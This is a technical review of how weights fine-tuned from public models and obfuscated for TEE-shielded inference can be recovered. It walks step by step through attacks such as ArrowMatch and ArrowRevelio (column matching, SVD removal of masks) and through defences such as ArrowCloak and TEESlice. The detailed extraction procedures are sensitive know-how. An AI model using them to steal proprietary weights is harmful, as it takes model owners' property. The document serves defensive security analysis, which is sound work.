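A distance of 0.0006 means that fine-tuning changed the column by only about 3.5% of its length. The average distances for ViT-Base, BERT-Base and GPT2-Base were between 0.0002 and 0.0013. Wrong columns match better than random ones would. The best wrong match has a measured similarity of 0.20, compared with about 0.11 expected for the best of 767 random columns of 768 numbers. This is still far below the right column's similarity of 0.9994.

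The value of the owner's model lies in the small change that fine-tuning makes to the public weights. On MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, an attacker who starts from the public GPT2-Base and trains on a little data gets 42.64% accuracy, compared with 81.15% with the plain fine-tuned weights.

Wang and colleagues say the angle is small because the owner needs the base model's general abilities, which a large change would damage. They also cite research showing that fine-tuning updates have low rank, sometimes as low as 0.5% of the matrix's full rank, and conclude that the change of direction must be limited. This second argument is much weaker evidence than the measured distances, because a low-rank change can be large. For example, adding multiples of a single fixed column to all the others is a rank-one change, but it can turn every column far from its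 original direction. ArrowCloak, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, deliberately does this.

As noted earlier, permuting or scaling the columns does not change their directions. For a positive multiplier λ, a protected column w and a public column u,

cos(λw, u) = λ(w · u) / (λ|w| · |u|) = cos(w, u)

A negative multiplier would only reverse the arrow, which a thief could allow for by ignoring the sign.

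### The two stages

In the first stage, the attacker takes each scrambled column, computes its cosine distance to every column of the same matrix in the base model, and assigns it to the nearest:

σ(i) = the j for which the distance between scrambled column i and public column j is smallest

This is the n² comparison described earlier. Wang and colleagues don't use the Hungarian algorithm, since with distances of 0.0006 and 0.80 two columns will rarely match the same position.

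In the second stage, the attacker rescales each scrambled column to the length of its public partner. This gives a good first guess because fine-tuning barely changes the lengths either. The attacker then loads the columns into a new model and trains it on labelled data equal to less than 1% of the owner's training set.

Suppose a public base model has the columns A = (4, 3, 0), B = (0, 4, −3) and C = (1, 2, 2). Fine-tuning changes them to (4.1, 2.9, 0.1), (0.1, 3.9, −3.2) and (1.1, 1.9, 2.0). The owner then multiplies them by 2, 0.5 and 3, and puts them in the order C, A, B. The thief sees (3.3, 5.7, 6.0), (8.2, 5.8, 0.2) and (0.05, 1.95, −1.6). Multiplying a column by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so the thief can match each column to the base column with the closest direction, then estimate the multiplier by comparing their lengths.

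| Scrambled column | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Column after restoring its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.3, 5.7, 6.0) | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.001 | (1.11, 1.92, 2.02), in place C |
| (8.2, 5.8, 0.2) | 0.0006 | 0.55 | 0.33 | (4.08, 2.89, 0.10), in place A |
| (0.05, 1.95, −1.6) | 0.52 | 0.001 | 0.90 | (0.10, 3.87, −3.17), in place B |

The restored columns are in the right order, and each is within about 1% of the fine-tuned one. The restored column in place C, (1.11, 1.92, 2.02), includes the owner's changes to the public column, (1, 2, 2), because the thief copied the protected column and used the public one only to find its place and length.

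Once a column is correctly placed, its only remaining error is its length, which is one number. For a 768 by 768 matrix, the thief therefore starts with 768 slightly wrong lengths to correct instead of 589,824 unknown weights, which is why so little training data is enough.

### What the attack recovered

Wang and colleagues tested twelve combinations of four models (ViT-Base, BERT-Base, GPT2-Base and GPT2-XL) with three image datasets and four text datasets. They attacked five defences. TransLinkGuard, Tempo, ShadowNet and Soter use the permutations, multipliers and masks described earlier, and Soter also keeps a fifth of the weights in the TEE. TSQP uses a secret multiplier and also trains the protected model so that its columns point away from the base model's.

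These are the accuracies of the attacker's copies for three of the twelve combinations.

| Defence | ViT-Base, 101 kinds of food (Food101) | GPT2-Base, MNLI | GPT2-XL, positive or negative review (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain weights) | 91.49% | 81.15% | 94.95% |
| TransLinkGuard | 85.56% | 81.15% | 94.95% |
| Tempo | 84.78% | 81.07% | 94.95% |
| ShadowNet | 84.61% | 81.08% | 94.95% |
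| Soter | 83.38% | 79.93% | 94.72% |
| TSQP | 81.83% | 73.29% | 95.18% |
| Whole model in the TEE (black-box) | 36.25% | 42.64% | 66.97% |

Over all twelve combinations and five defences, the copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as a black-box copy, compared with 1.70 times for copies made from plain weights. The figure was 0.64 when the attacker trained from the scrambled weights without matching them, which is the test designers had used to show that their schemes worked.

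The first stage placed every column correctly in all eight text combinations with the two base-sized models, and at least 99.98% of columns correctly for the image model. The recovered lengths were always within about 2% of the true ones. They were least accurate for the images of food, where the copies fell six to ten points short of the plain weights, so errors in the lengths may account for part of that gap.

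The tested models are small and old by current standards, and all the tasks are classification. The largest model, GPT2-XL, has 1.5 billion parameters. Later work partly addresses these limitations. Zhou and colleagues report that their attack, which also compares columns with a public base model, produces accurate copies of two Qwen2.5 models. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) first remove the masks that ArrowCloak adds, then match the columns to a public checkpoint. They placed at least 99.92% of the columns correctly in six tests that included image segmentation and image-generating diffusion models. Fine-tuning evidently leaves column directions recognisable in more than text classifiers.

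### The earlier finding that public models undo partial shielding

Zhang and colleagues had already shown in *No Privacy Left Outside* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) how much a public model helps a thief. They tested a wider family of designs, most of which put some of a network's weights in the TEE and leave the rest exposed. They found fifteen such designs in papers from 2018 to 2023, excluded five that didn't fit their threat model, sorted the other ten into five groups, and attacked one design from each group.

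The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture, overwrites its layers with whatever weights the design exposes, and trains the result on a small number of queries. The public weights take the place of the weights that the TEE hides. Earlier designers had mostly tested attackers who had to use random numbers instead.

Zhang and colleagues ran this attack on three image networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), with four datasets each. The last column of this table shows one of these twelve cases, ResNet18 sorting images into 100 classes.

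| Design | What the TEE hides | Average accuracy, as a multiple of black-box | ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain weights) | Nothing | 4.28 | 81.63% |
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 | 70.11% |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 | 78.01% |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of weights | 3.91 | 74.84% |
| Soter | A random fifth of the layers, and a multiplier for the rest | 3.76 | 79.28% |
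| ShadowNet | The activations, masks and column order | 4.28 | 78.51% |
| Whole model | Everything | 1.00 | 15.41% |

The figure for plain weights is given as 4.24 or 4.26 elsewhere in the same paper, a difference too small to matter here. ShadowNet, the only design in the table that masks and reorders the weights, did no better on average than no protection.

Hiding more layers was impractical. For the four designs that let the owner choose how much of the network to hide, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the computation the TEE had to do to reduce the attacker to the black-box level. The averages ranged from 82% to 95%, and the amount varied unpredictably with the data. When the layers nearest the output of AlexNet were hidden, the TEE had to do 39% of the computation on one dataset and 100% on another. An owner would have to run the attack to find out how much to hide, and would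 usually have to hide nearly everything.

### Taking the masks off ShadowNet

ShadowNet's masks would defeat a direct comparison with a public model, because each is much larger than the weight column it covers. But the GPU also holds the masks themselves, shuffled in among the masked columns, and several weight columns share each mask. Zhang and colleagues remove the masks by subtraction:

1. Subtract every column from every other one.
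2. Keep the differences whose numbers vary little (a variance below 0.01). If two columns contain the same mask, it cancels and leaves only weights, which are small. If they contain different masks, the difference remains large.
3. Compare each recovered weight column with the public model's columns in the same layer, and put it in the place of the nearest.
4. Train the result on the queried data.

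For example, let two weight columns be (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1, 0.2), and let both use the mask (7, −5, 9). The GPU holds the mask and the masked columns (7.1, −5.2, 9.1) and (6.9, −4.9, 9.2). Subtracting the mask from either masked column recovers its weights. Subtracting the second masked column from the first gives (0.2, −0.3, −0.1), which is also small but is the difference between the two weight columns. Zhang and colleagues say such differences are easy to remove, and a thief could recognise many of them because they would match no public column well.

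Zhang and colleagues set the number of columns to 1.2 times the original, rounded up. A layer of 64 weight columns therefore grows to 77, which form only 2,926 pairs. The attack recovered more than 95% of the column positions.

Zhang and colleagues describe ShadowNet as using only masks and a permutation, but Sun and colleagues' design also multiplies each weight column by a secret number. With these multipliers, subtraction would give a column with the right direction but the wrong length. Step 3 would then work less well, because Zhang and colleagues compare columns by straight-line distance, which depends on length. ArrowMatch avoids this problem by using cosine similarity, and Wang and colleagues included the multipliers when they attacked ShadowNet.

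### TEESlice and the public backbone

Zhang and colleagues trace all these failures to owners deciding what to hide only after training the whole model on private data. By then, every weight carries some private information. Their alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before training.

The owner freezes the weights of a public model, called the backbone, and trains only small new layers, called slices, on the private data. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and feeds into another. The device's GPU runs the backbone's matrix products, and the TEE runs the slices and the activation functions. The only weights a thief can read from the GPU's memory are therefore public.

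The slices must be small enough to run in a slow TEE. Training starts with many slices, each about eighteen times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds. Every slice has a learned number that sets how strongly it affects the output. The training procedure repeatedly deletes the slices with the smallest numbers, then retrains, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of a normally trained model's.

Copies of models protected this way were on average 1.23 times as accurate as black-box copies. The TEE did about 5% of the computation. Protection reduced accuracy by a relative 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, where the protected model was usually better than the original because its backbone was a stronger network. On a desktop computer with an SGX processor, the protected models handled 41 to 86 images a second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 for completely shielded models and 103 to 495 for unshielded ones.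 The approach also worked on BART, a language model, where copies averaged 55.49% on three text tasks, compared with 56.05% for black-box copies.

TEESlice avoids the matching problem because it has no private weights outside the TEE to match. However, the owner has to train the model in this form, and the tests cover only modest networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest extending it to large language models with LoRA, a method that freezes the base model and trains only a small addition, the product of two narrow matrices. They did not test this, but the small amount of computation is promising. At a width of 768, a rank-16 addition takes 24,576 multiplications per token, about 4% of the 589,824 for the full matrix.

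Fine-tuning with LoRA and merging the addition into the shipped weights gives a vendor almost no protection against ArrowMatch. Wang and colleagues tested this with rank-16 LoRA on three models. When the models were protected by the older defences, ArrowMatch's copies were 1.66 to 1.70 times as accurate as black-box copies, compared with 1.75 times for copies made from unprotected weights.

### Fine-tuning that moves the weights further

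The measured distances suggest that longer or rougher training would have to change a model's weights by a very large amount to prevent a match with the public base model. If fine-tuning changes a column in a random direction, the correct public column stays closer than the typical runner-up until the change is nearly five times the column's length. The change that Wang and colleagues measured was about 140 times smaller than that.

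The ArrowMatch experiments used light fine-tuning, with three passes over the data for the base-sized text models and ten for the image model. Zhang and colleagues also started from public weights but trained for 100 passes, and they still recovered over 95% of the column positions in ShadowNet. Recovery in ArrowMatch was nearly perfect, but the longer training may not explain the difference, because the networks, the defence and the method of comparing columns also differed.

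TSQP is the most direct test because its training deliberately moves the model away from the base. Wang and colleagues searched its settings for the strongest separation that kept the model accurate, but the attacker's copies still averaged 1.64 times the black-box accuracy. Compared with unprotected weights, TSQP lowered the copies' accuracy most for ViT-Base on Food101, by about ten points. The drop was about eight points for GPT2-Base on MNLI, and there was none for GPT2-XL. This supports Wang and colleagues' claim that a model can't move far from its base and keep what it learned there, at least when the owner has only a small dataset to retrain it.

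Owners with larger budgets might be able to make matching harder. A company could continue pre-training an open model for months on its own text, or replace some layers with new ones trained from random numbers, which would have no public counterpart. Neither paper tested models like these. The estimate of five times a column's length is the best available guide, though real training does not move columns in random directions.

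### Models with no public relative

The developers of the most capable commercial models pre-train them and keep the weights private, so the attacks described so far have no public base model to compare the columns with. Wang and colleagues write that if no pre-trained relative is available, for instance because the owner trained the model from scratch, simpler obfuscation schemes "may also be viable", but they did not test this.

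Without a public base model to match against, secret permutations would more plausibly protect weights than secret multipliers. A scheme like Soter's multiplies a whole layer by one number, so a thief still has only one unknown for each exposed layer and could probably fit those few numbers from queries. A secret order for 768 columns is much harder to fit. Soter's main protection would come from the one-fifth of layers it keeps in the TEE, which the thief could no longer fill in with public weights.

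A thief might try to use another company's model, which started from different random weights, as the reference. Comparing the columns directly fails because each number in a column corresponds to a neuron in the previous layer, and separately trained networks order those neurons differently. A column (4, 3, 0) in one network could appear as (0, 4, 3) in the other. The two columns do the same job, but the cosine distance between them is 0.52.

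*Git Re-Basin* describes a method for merging networks that reorders the units within each layer of one network to match another. The method solves an assignment problem for one layer while holding its neighbours fixed, moves to the next layer, and repeats until nothing changes. Ainsworth and colleagues used it to average two separately trained, very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 without a loss in performance. Separate training runs can therefore arrive at similar networks whose units are in different orders.

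That result gives a thief a possible but weak method. The thief would need a network of the same shape trained on similar data, and nobody outside the company has one for a leading language model. The method also relies on the order of one layer's outputs matching the order of the next layer's inputs, and schemes such as TransLinkGuard deliberately break this link. Averaging two networks' weights can work well even when their columns are much further apart than 0.0006.

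A thief might be able to work out the order from the protected transformer alone, without a second model. All the transformer's layers read from and add to the same running list of numbers, and TransLinkGuard shuffles that list differently for each layer. If some positions in the list consistently have larger weights than others, a thief could measure the size of the weights at each position in two layers and match positions of similar size. This is a conjecture, and the match would probably be rough because size is a single number for each position.

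A private base model also helps only while it stays private. Companies often make several products from one base. If one product's plain weights leak, or the company releases an old version, a thief has a reference for all the others.

Some attacks don't need a public base model. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes one against a system like TransLinkGuard, in which the TEE disguises data with random numbers drawn from a fixed, precomputed set. The attacker uses these numbers to recover the secret permutations layer by layer and can then unlock all the weights. The attack works on the data that pass between the TEE and the GPU, so a model trained from scratch would be just as exposed.

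## Hiding the direction of each column at low cost

ArrowMatch succeeds because a permutation or a multiplier leaves each column pointing the same way, so to stop it an owner has to change the directions too. A full random mask would do that, but removing it would take the TEE as much computation as the product it sent to the GPU. Designers have therefore looked for masks that hide directions but take much less computation to remove.

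### What a mask costs to remove

The arithmetic needed to remove a mask depends on the mask's rank. A mask of rank r is the product of two narrow matrices, R = BCᵀ, where B and C each have n rows and r columns. The TEE computes XB, then multiplies the result by Cᵀ. Each step takes nrl multiplications for l tokens, for a total of 2nrl, compared with n²l for the full product. At a width of 768, removing a rank-1 mask takes 0.3% as many multiplications as the full product. At rank 384, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would by multiplying by the weights itself, so offloading gains nothing.

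An owner can also hide directions by mixing columns. GroupCover, a design from 2024, sorts the columns into a small number of groups, k, and replaces each column with a secret blend of its group. Wang and colleagues estimate that unmixing takes O(n²l/k) operations. With four groups, the TEE would do about a quarter of the GPU's work. They accept that GroupCover hides directions but left it out of their tests because unmixing takes this much computation.

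Most other designers had kept matrix multiplication out of the TEE and changed one column at a time. Wang and colleagues noticed that multiplying the input by a single column takes only nl operations, about as many as putting the outputs back in order. A rank-1 mask needs only one such multiplication.

### One secret vector for the whole matrix

Wang and colleagues built their own defence, ArrowCloak, on this observation. For each weight matrix, the owner does the following.

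1. Draw a secret number kⱼ for each column wⱼ, and add up the columns in those proportions to get a single vector, v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ.
2. Multiply each column by its own secret number pᵢ and add its own secret multiple of v: wᵢ′ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.
3. Shuffle the resulting columns and give them to the GPU.

The GPU returns Xwᵢ′ for every column. The TEE computes Xv once, puts the answers in order, and recovers

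Xwᵢ = (Xwᵢ′ − qᵢ · Xv) / pᵢ

Suppose the private columns are (2, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 2) and (−1, −2, 1), and every kⱼ is 1, so v = (0, 0, 4). With multipliers of 2, 1 and 3 and mask amounts of 5, 8 and 2, the GPU gets (4, 2, 22), (−1, 1, 34) and (−3, −6, 11) in a secret order. All three now point closer to the direction of v. Suppose also that the public model's columns are (2, 1.1, 0.9), (−1, 0.9, 2) and (−1.1, −2, 1). The column (4, 2, 22) has a cosine of 0.77 with the second public column and 0.54 with the first, so an attacker who compares directions would match it to the second, although the first is correct.

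Real columns show the same effect. In the three models Wang and colleagues measured, the average cosine distance between a protected column and its public counterpart was at most 0.0013 before obfuscation. ArrowCloak raised it to about 0.90, close to the 1.00 of unrelated columns. The ArrowMatch attack then did little better than a black-box attack.

| Protected model and task | Copy under the best older scheme | Copy under ArrowCloak | Black-box copy |
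|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 86.77% | 55.23% | 44.08% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 90.37% | 73.51% | 55.28% |
| GPT2-Base, SST-2 | 89.45% | 52.87% | 48.85% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 94.72% | 60.21% | 66.97% |

Across the twelve combinations of model and task, the copies averaged 1.10 times the black-box accuracy under ArrowCloak and 1.65 times under the best older scheme. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the ratio under ArrowCloak was 1.01.

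The extra security slows the model somewhat. GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 6.0 seconds with ShadowNet, which does not hide directions, and 4.3 seconds when offloaded with unprotected weights. Running the model entirely inside the TEE took just under four times as long as using ArrowCloak. Undoing the obfuscation took about 41% of ArrowCloak's running time.

All these security tests used ArrowMatch, which ignores v. Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to stop this attack, and the tests show that it does. For attacks that nobody had yet designed, the researchers relied on a mathematical argument.

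### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Learning with Errors (LWE) is a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Someone picks a secret list s of whole numbers and a modulus q, and from then on keeps only remainders after division by q. They publish many pairs (a, b), where a is a random list and

b = a · s + e (mod q)

Here e is a small random error, different for each pair. The task is to find s from the pairs. With q = 17 and s = (3, 5), the list a = (2, 7) gives 6 + 35 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. An error of 1 makes the published value 8.

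Without the errors, a thief could solve for s from a few pairs by ordinary elimination. The errors prevent this because each step of the elimination combines and magnifies them until the answer can't be recovered. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists for long lists. The remainders matter too, because if the numbers never wrap around at q, then under fairly mild conditions a thief can find s by least squares, the method for fitting a line through scattered points.

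To connect ArrowCloak with LWE, Wang and colleagues write its three steps as a single matrix H̃, so that the GPU's weights are W′ = WH̃. The public weights W_pre then satisfy

W_pre = W′ · H̃⁻¹ + (W_pre − W)

This looks like the LWE formula, with W_pre as b and W′ as a, both of which the thief knows. The secret is H̃⁻¹, and the error is the change made by fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues multiply all these matrices by a power of two, round them to whole numbers, and conclude that finding the secret means solving an LWE problem.

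They also checked whether the error meets LWE's requirement, which is a bell curve with a standard deviation above 2√n, or about 55 for n = 768. A statistical test found no significant evidence against a bell curve, and the standard deviation of the rounded errors exceeded the threshold for every model.

### Why the argument fails

In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026), Liu and colleagues audited this argument and concluded that it provides no evidence about how hard ArrowCloak is to break.

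Their most basic objection is that the reduction goes in the wrong direction. To show that a scheme is as hard to break as LWE, a proof has to turn an arbitrary LWE problem into an instance of the scheme, so that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrite ArrowCloak in the form of LWE, which could show at most that a method for solving LWE would also break ArrowCloak. Easy problems can also have this form. For example, an LWE problem in which every error happens to be zero can be solved by elimination.

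The rounding does not preserve ArrowCloak's equation either, because the product W′ · H̃⁻¹ is scaled twice and the other terms only once. For example, multiplying each number in 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 by 8 gives whole numbers, but the left side becomes 4 × 2 = 8 and the right side becomes 1. Taking remainders does not fix the mismatch. A correct version would need an extra rescaling step and would have to account for the rounding errors that step adds.

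LWE also requires a uniformly random public matrix and errors drawn independently of it, but in ArrowCloak the private weights determine both. The secret has a rigid structure too, because the owner builds it from one shuffle, two lists of numbers and one shared vector. Checking the errors alone can't reveal these problems.

Even those checks gave mixed results when Liu and colleagues repeated them on their own models. The rounded errors passed the test for a bell curve in all 73 protected layers of BERT and 39 of the 48 in GPT-2, but in only 1 of 48 in an image classifier and in none of 256 across two image generators. Every layer passed the size threshold of 55, but that is weak evidence because a large enough scaling factor would push almost any error past it.

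Chiang, Zingg, Kostiainen and Capkun had found a fault in the argument shortly before. Their preprint *MOSAIC*, published on July 31, 2026, includes an appendix on ArrowCloak. According to Liu and colleagues, the appendix shows that an observer can tell ArrowCloak's results from those produced by replacing the fine-tuning change with fresh, independent random noise. The change therefore does not behave like an LWE error. Chiang and colleagues did not test whether a thief could recover the weights.

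These faults remove a reason to trust ArrowCloak, but they don't break it. A scheme can resist attack without a proof of this kind. AES, the standard cipher, has no reduction to a hard mathematical problem, yet no one has found a practical way to break it. Liu and colleagues also distinguish between lacking a proof and being breakable, and they went on to look for an attack.

### Finding and removing the shared vector

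The ArrowRevelio attack needs only the public base model and the scrambled weights on the GPU. It sends no queries to the protected model and uses no training data.

1. Find the direction of v. The attacker subtracts the average column from the scrambled matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that lists the directions in a matrix from the strongest to the weakest. The strongest, û, is almost exactly the direction of v.
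2. Remove it. From every scrambled column and every public column, the attacker subtracts the part that lies along û, replacing w with w − (û · w)û. The mask disappears, and only one of the 768 dimensions goes with it.
3. Match the columns. The attacker computes the cosine of every public column with every scrambled one and uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching.
4. Undo the rest. For each matched pair, the attacker finds the numbers p and b for which p times the public column plus b times û comes closest to the scrambled column. The restored column is (wᵢ′ − bû) / p.

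In the three-column example, v points along the third axis. Suppose the thief has found that direction, although three columns would be too few to find it reliably. The thief removes it by ignoring the last number in each column. The scrambled columns become (4, 2), (−1, 1) and (−3, −6), and the public ones become (2, 1.1), (−1, 0.9) and (−1.1, −2). Each scrambled column then has a cosine above 0.99 with its true partner. For (4, 2, 22), the best fit is p = 1.96 and b = 20.2, which gives a restored column of (2.04, 1.02, 0.90), compared with the private column (2, 1, 1).

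The last number of the restored column is the public model's 0.90, not the owner's 1. In general, the thief gets the owner's version of a column in every direction except û, where the thief gets the public version. This is because b absorbs everything along û, including any change that fine-tuning made there. The thief loses very little, since 767 of the 768 dimensions are intact.

The mask is easy to find because it is so strong. In ArrowCloak's released code, each kⱼ is a whole number from 0 to 4, so v is a weighted sum of hundreds of columns. If the columns are roughly at right angles, v is about 68 times as long as a typical column at a width of 768. The multiples qᵢ vary by about 3 on either side of their average, so the masks differ from column to column by around 200 column lengths. The masks all lie along one line, and nothing else in the matrix is nearly as strong, whereas independent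 random changes of that size would make matching hopeless.

Liu and colleagues prove that the mask stands out more as matrices get wider, under conditions that their test models appeared to meet. In the protected layers of three classifiers, the estimated direction was always within 0.032 degrees of the true one.

Shrinking the mask would not solve the owner's problem, because a mask large enough to hide any one column is easy to spot once the thief has all of them. For 768 random columns of 768 numbers, the strongest direction has a singular value of about two column lengths. A shared mask that is typically s times as long as a column has a singular value of about √768 × s, or 28s, column lengths. By the earlier estimate, hiding a column takes a change of about five times its length, so the mask's singular value would be about 140 column lengths. Real weight matrices have strong directions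 of their own, so the gap would be smaller.

### What ArrowRevelio recovered

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, using ArrowCloak's released code and fresh secrets for every layer. Four of the six allow a direct comparison of performance.

| Protected model and task | Columns matched | Protected model's score | Copy's score | Same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
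| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, outlining polyps in medical images | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

The scores are accuracies, except in the last row, where the score measures how well the model's outlines overlap the correct ones. On BERT and SST-2, ArrowMatch had reached only 73.51% against ArrowCloak, even with labelled data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their own copy of BERT, but the 18-point gap between the results is too large to be explained by that difference.

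The other two tests used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, fine-tuned on pictures of jewellery in one test and emoji in the other. ArrowRevelio matched 100% of the columns in both tests. Given the same prompts and random seeds, the copy of the emoji model drew the same main subject as the original but often changed accessories, backgrounds and outlines. Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because small errors in the weights build up over the many steps of generating an image. These differences would probably not matter to a thief who wants a similar product.

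Attacking BERT took 11.5 seconds on a workstation with one GPU. The attack also worked when the errors met the conditions that Wang and colleagues had set for LWE. Liu and colleagues made an artificial protected model by adding Gaussian noise to the public weights of an image classifier, and still matched 99.91% of the columns.

ArrowRevelio needs the right base model. When Liu and colleagues used a separately pre-trained version of GPT-2, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, about what random guessing would give, and the copy's accuracy fell to 51.83% on a task with two possible answers. A thief who isn't sure of the base model can try several and see which one gives clear matches. The average gap between the best and second-best cosine was 0.80 for the true base model and 0.009 for the separately pre-trained one. This supports the view that these schemes are vulnerable because the model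 has a public relative, and that keeping the relative's name secret helps little.

### Masks with more directions

An owner could replace the single vector v with several secret vectors and add a different blend of them to each column, which gives a mask of higher rank r. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT with SST-2, using masks of rank 64 to 512. The thief only has to remove the r strongest directions instead of one, and can find r from a sudden drop in the singular values. This drop gave the correct r in every layer at every rank tested.

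| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Copy agrees with the protected model | TEE's arithmetic, relative to running the matrices itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Matching still works because a few hundred dimensions are more than enough. With a rank-512 mask, each column has 256 dimensions outside the mask, where two unrelated columns typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 and true partners have a much higher one.

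Agreement falls because the restored columns take more of their content from the public model. At rank 512, two thirds of each column's dimensions come from the public weights and one third from the owner's. With two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than random guessing.

However, the masks provide security only at ranks too high to be useful. The TEE's work grows in proportion to the rank, and at rank 512 it equals the work of running all the protected matrices inside the TEE. This break-even rank is higher than the 384 for a square matrix because BERT also has matrices four times as wide, for which masking takes relatively less work. At rank 256 the TEE does half the full work, and the copy still agrees with the protected model on about three in four inputs.

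The figures for the higher ranks may also make the defence look stronger than it is, since ArrowRevelio uses no training data. ArrowMatch ends by training its copy on a few labelled examples. A thief who did the same here, starting with a correct matching and some of the owner's weights, might do considerably better than 74% at rank 256. Zhou and colleagues count ArrowCloak's mask among the low-rank masks covered by Collapse, their more general attack.

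### Hiding the mask among decoys

In *MirageNet*, Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) present ConvShatter, a different approach for image networks. A layer of such a network consists of kernels, small filters that slide over the image, and each kernel corresponds to a weight column. ConvShatter mixes decoy kernels with the real ones.

1. The owner shuffles the channels inside each kernel, using one secret order for the whole layer. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that make up the layer's input.
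2. The owner generates some random kernels. Some of these are helpers, which form the mask, and the rest are decoys.
3. The owner adds up the helpers in secret proportions to get one mask m, and subtracts m from every real kernel.
4. The GPU gets the changed kernels, the helpers and the decoys, and applies all of them to the input.
5. The TEE combines the helpers' results in the secret proportions, adds the sum to the result for each real kernel, and restores the original order.

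The TEE does little work because it combines the helpers' results only once per layer. In tests on small image networks, ConvShatter did not change accuracy and ran at 71% of the speed of the same TEE and GPU without obfuscation, compared with 56% for GroupCover. The abstract also claims a 16% reduction in overhead, but it has a drafting note next to that number to fill in the real value, so the preprint appears unfinished.

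Zheng and colleagues tested security by training copies of networks under several defences and averaging the copies' accuracy as a multiple of the black-box figure, which is the accuracy a thief could reach by training on queries alone. Unprotected networks scored 2.60, ShadowNet 1.95, GroupCover 1.14 and ConvShatter 0.56. A thief could score 1 by ignoring the scrambled weights, so 0.56 shows only that the attacks tested did worse than training on queries alone, and it doesn't rule out a better attack.

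The published algorithm suggests one. It subtracts the same m from every real kernel in a layer, so m cancels when a thief subtracts one changed kernel from another:

(Wᵢ − m) − (Wⱼ − m) = Wᵢ − Wⱼ

The length of that difference doesn't depend on the order of the channels either, because every kernel has the same order. A thief could therefore measure the distance between each pair of kernels on the GPU and look for the same pattern in the public model, where helpers and decoys would have no counterparts. This attack is an untested inference from the algorithm, and fine-tuning would blur the distances somewhat. Elsewhere in the preprint, Zheng and colleagues mention rescaling the kernels and giving each one its own proportions, which would prevent the simple subtraction from working. Separate proportions would still leave a mask of low rank, since they recommend only 4 to 16 helpers.

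### Adding real errors to the mask

LWE can provide a mask that adds little computation if the owner builds the errors into it instead of relying on fine-tuning to supply them. The mask is then R = BCᵀ + E, where B and C are narrow secret matrices and E is a full matrix of small random errors. The TEE subtracts the low-rank part using 2nrl multiplications and leaves the errors in, so each answer is off by a small amount, XE. If LWE is hard and the owner chooses suitable whole numbers and a modulus, a thief can't tell R from a completely random mask, so a singular value decomposition wouldn't help the thief remove it.

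Chiang and colleagues' own proposal in *MOSAIC* seems to belong to this family. A short notice on a link-sharing site run by the security firm zkSecurity describes it as a way to run language models of about 70 billion parameters on untrusted hardware. According to the notice, the system masks matrix products, with security resting on LWE and a related problem, learning parity with noise, and it matches ordinary 16-bit accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test. A commenter on the site replied that a single benchmark can't show how errors build up over long outputs.

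*Maverick* (2026), which presents a rival system, measured MOSAIC's speed using MOSAIC's own code. The test needed one trusted Nvidia H200 GPU and three untrusted ones, because the masked weights fill about 290 GB. Each generated token took 479 milliseconds on the untrusted GPUs and 43 on the trusted one. Maverick took 22 milliseconds on a single untrusted GPU and between 19 and 27 on the trusted one, and it adds no noise to the answers. The comparison is rough, however, because the two systems give different guarantees and only MOSAIC's times include preparing the masks. MOSAIC also ran with a trusted GPU as powerful as the untrusted ones, which the owner of a phone or an ordinary desktop computer does not have.

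## Changing the secret over time and reusing it

The TEE can change the secret while the model runs, drawing a new permutation, new multipliers and a new mask every few rounds and scrambling the weights again. The customer then collects only a little data under each secret, which should defeat any attack that needs a lot of data under the same one. Soter, ArrowCloak and LoRO, a 2025 design that hides weights under a low-rank mask, all change their secrets in this way.

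The weights underneath stay the same, however, so a thief can record several scrambled copies of one matrix. Extra copies can help because these schemes use operations that take little compute but leave part of the weights uncovered. A new secret may leave a different part uncovered. Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secret more often can make a model easier to steal. Their attack, Collapse (September 2026), compares the scrambled copies. Keeping one secret forever is no safer for ArrowCloak, because Liu and colleagues broke it with a single copy.

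### One formula for seven schemes

Collapse attacks a general form that covers all the schemes Zhou and colleagues surveyed:

W′ = (W + S + L)DΠ

W is the private weight matrix and W′ is what the GPU holds. The other four letters are secrets in the TEE.

| Letter | What it does | Schemes that use it |
|---|---|---|
| S, a sparse mask | Changes a few of the weights and leaves the rest alone | NNSplitter, Magnitude |
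| L, a low-rank mask | Adds the product of two narrow matrices | LoRO, ArrowCloak |
| D, a diagonal matrix | Multiplies each column by its own number | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak |
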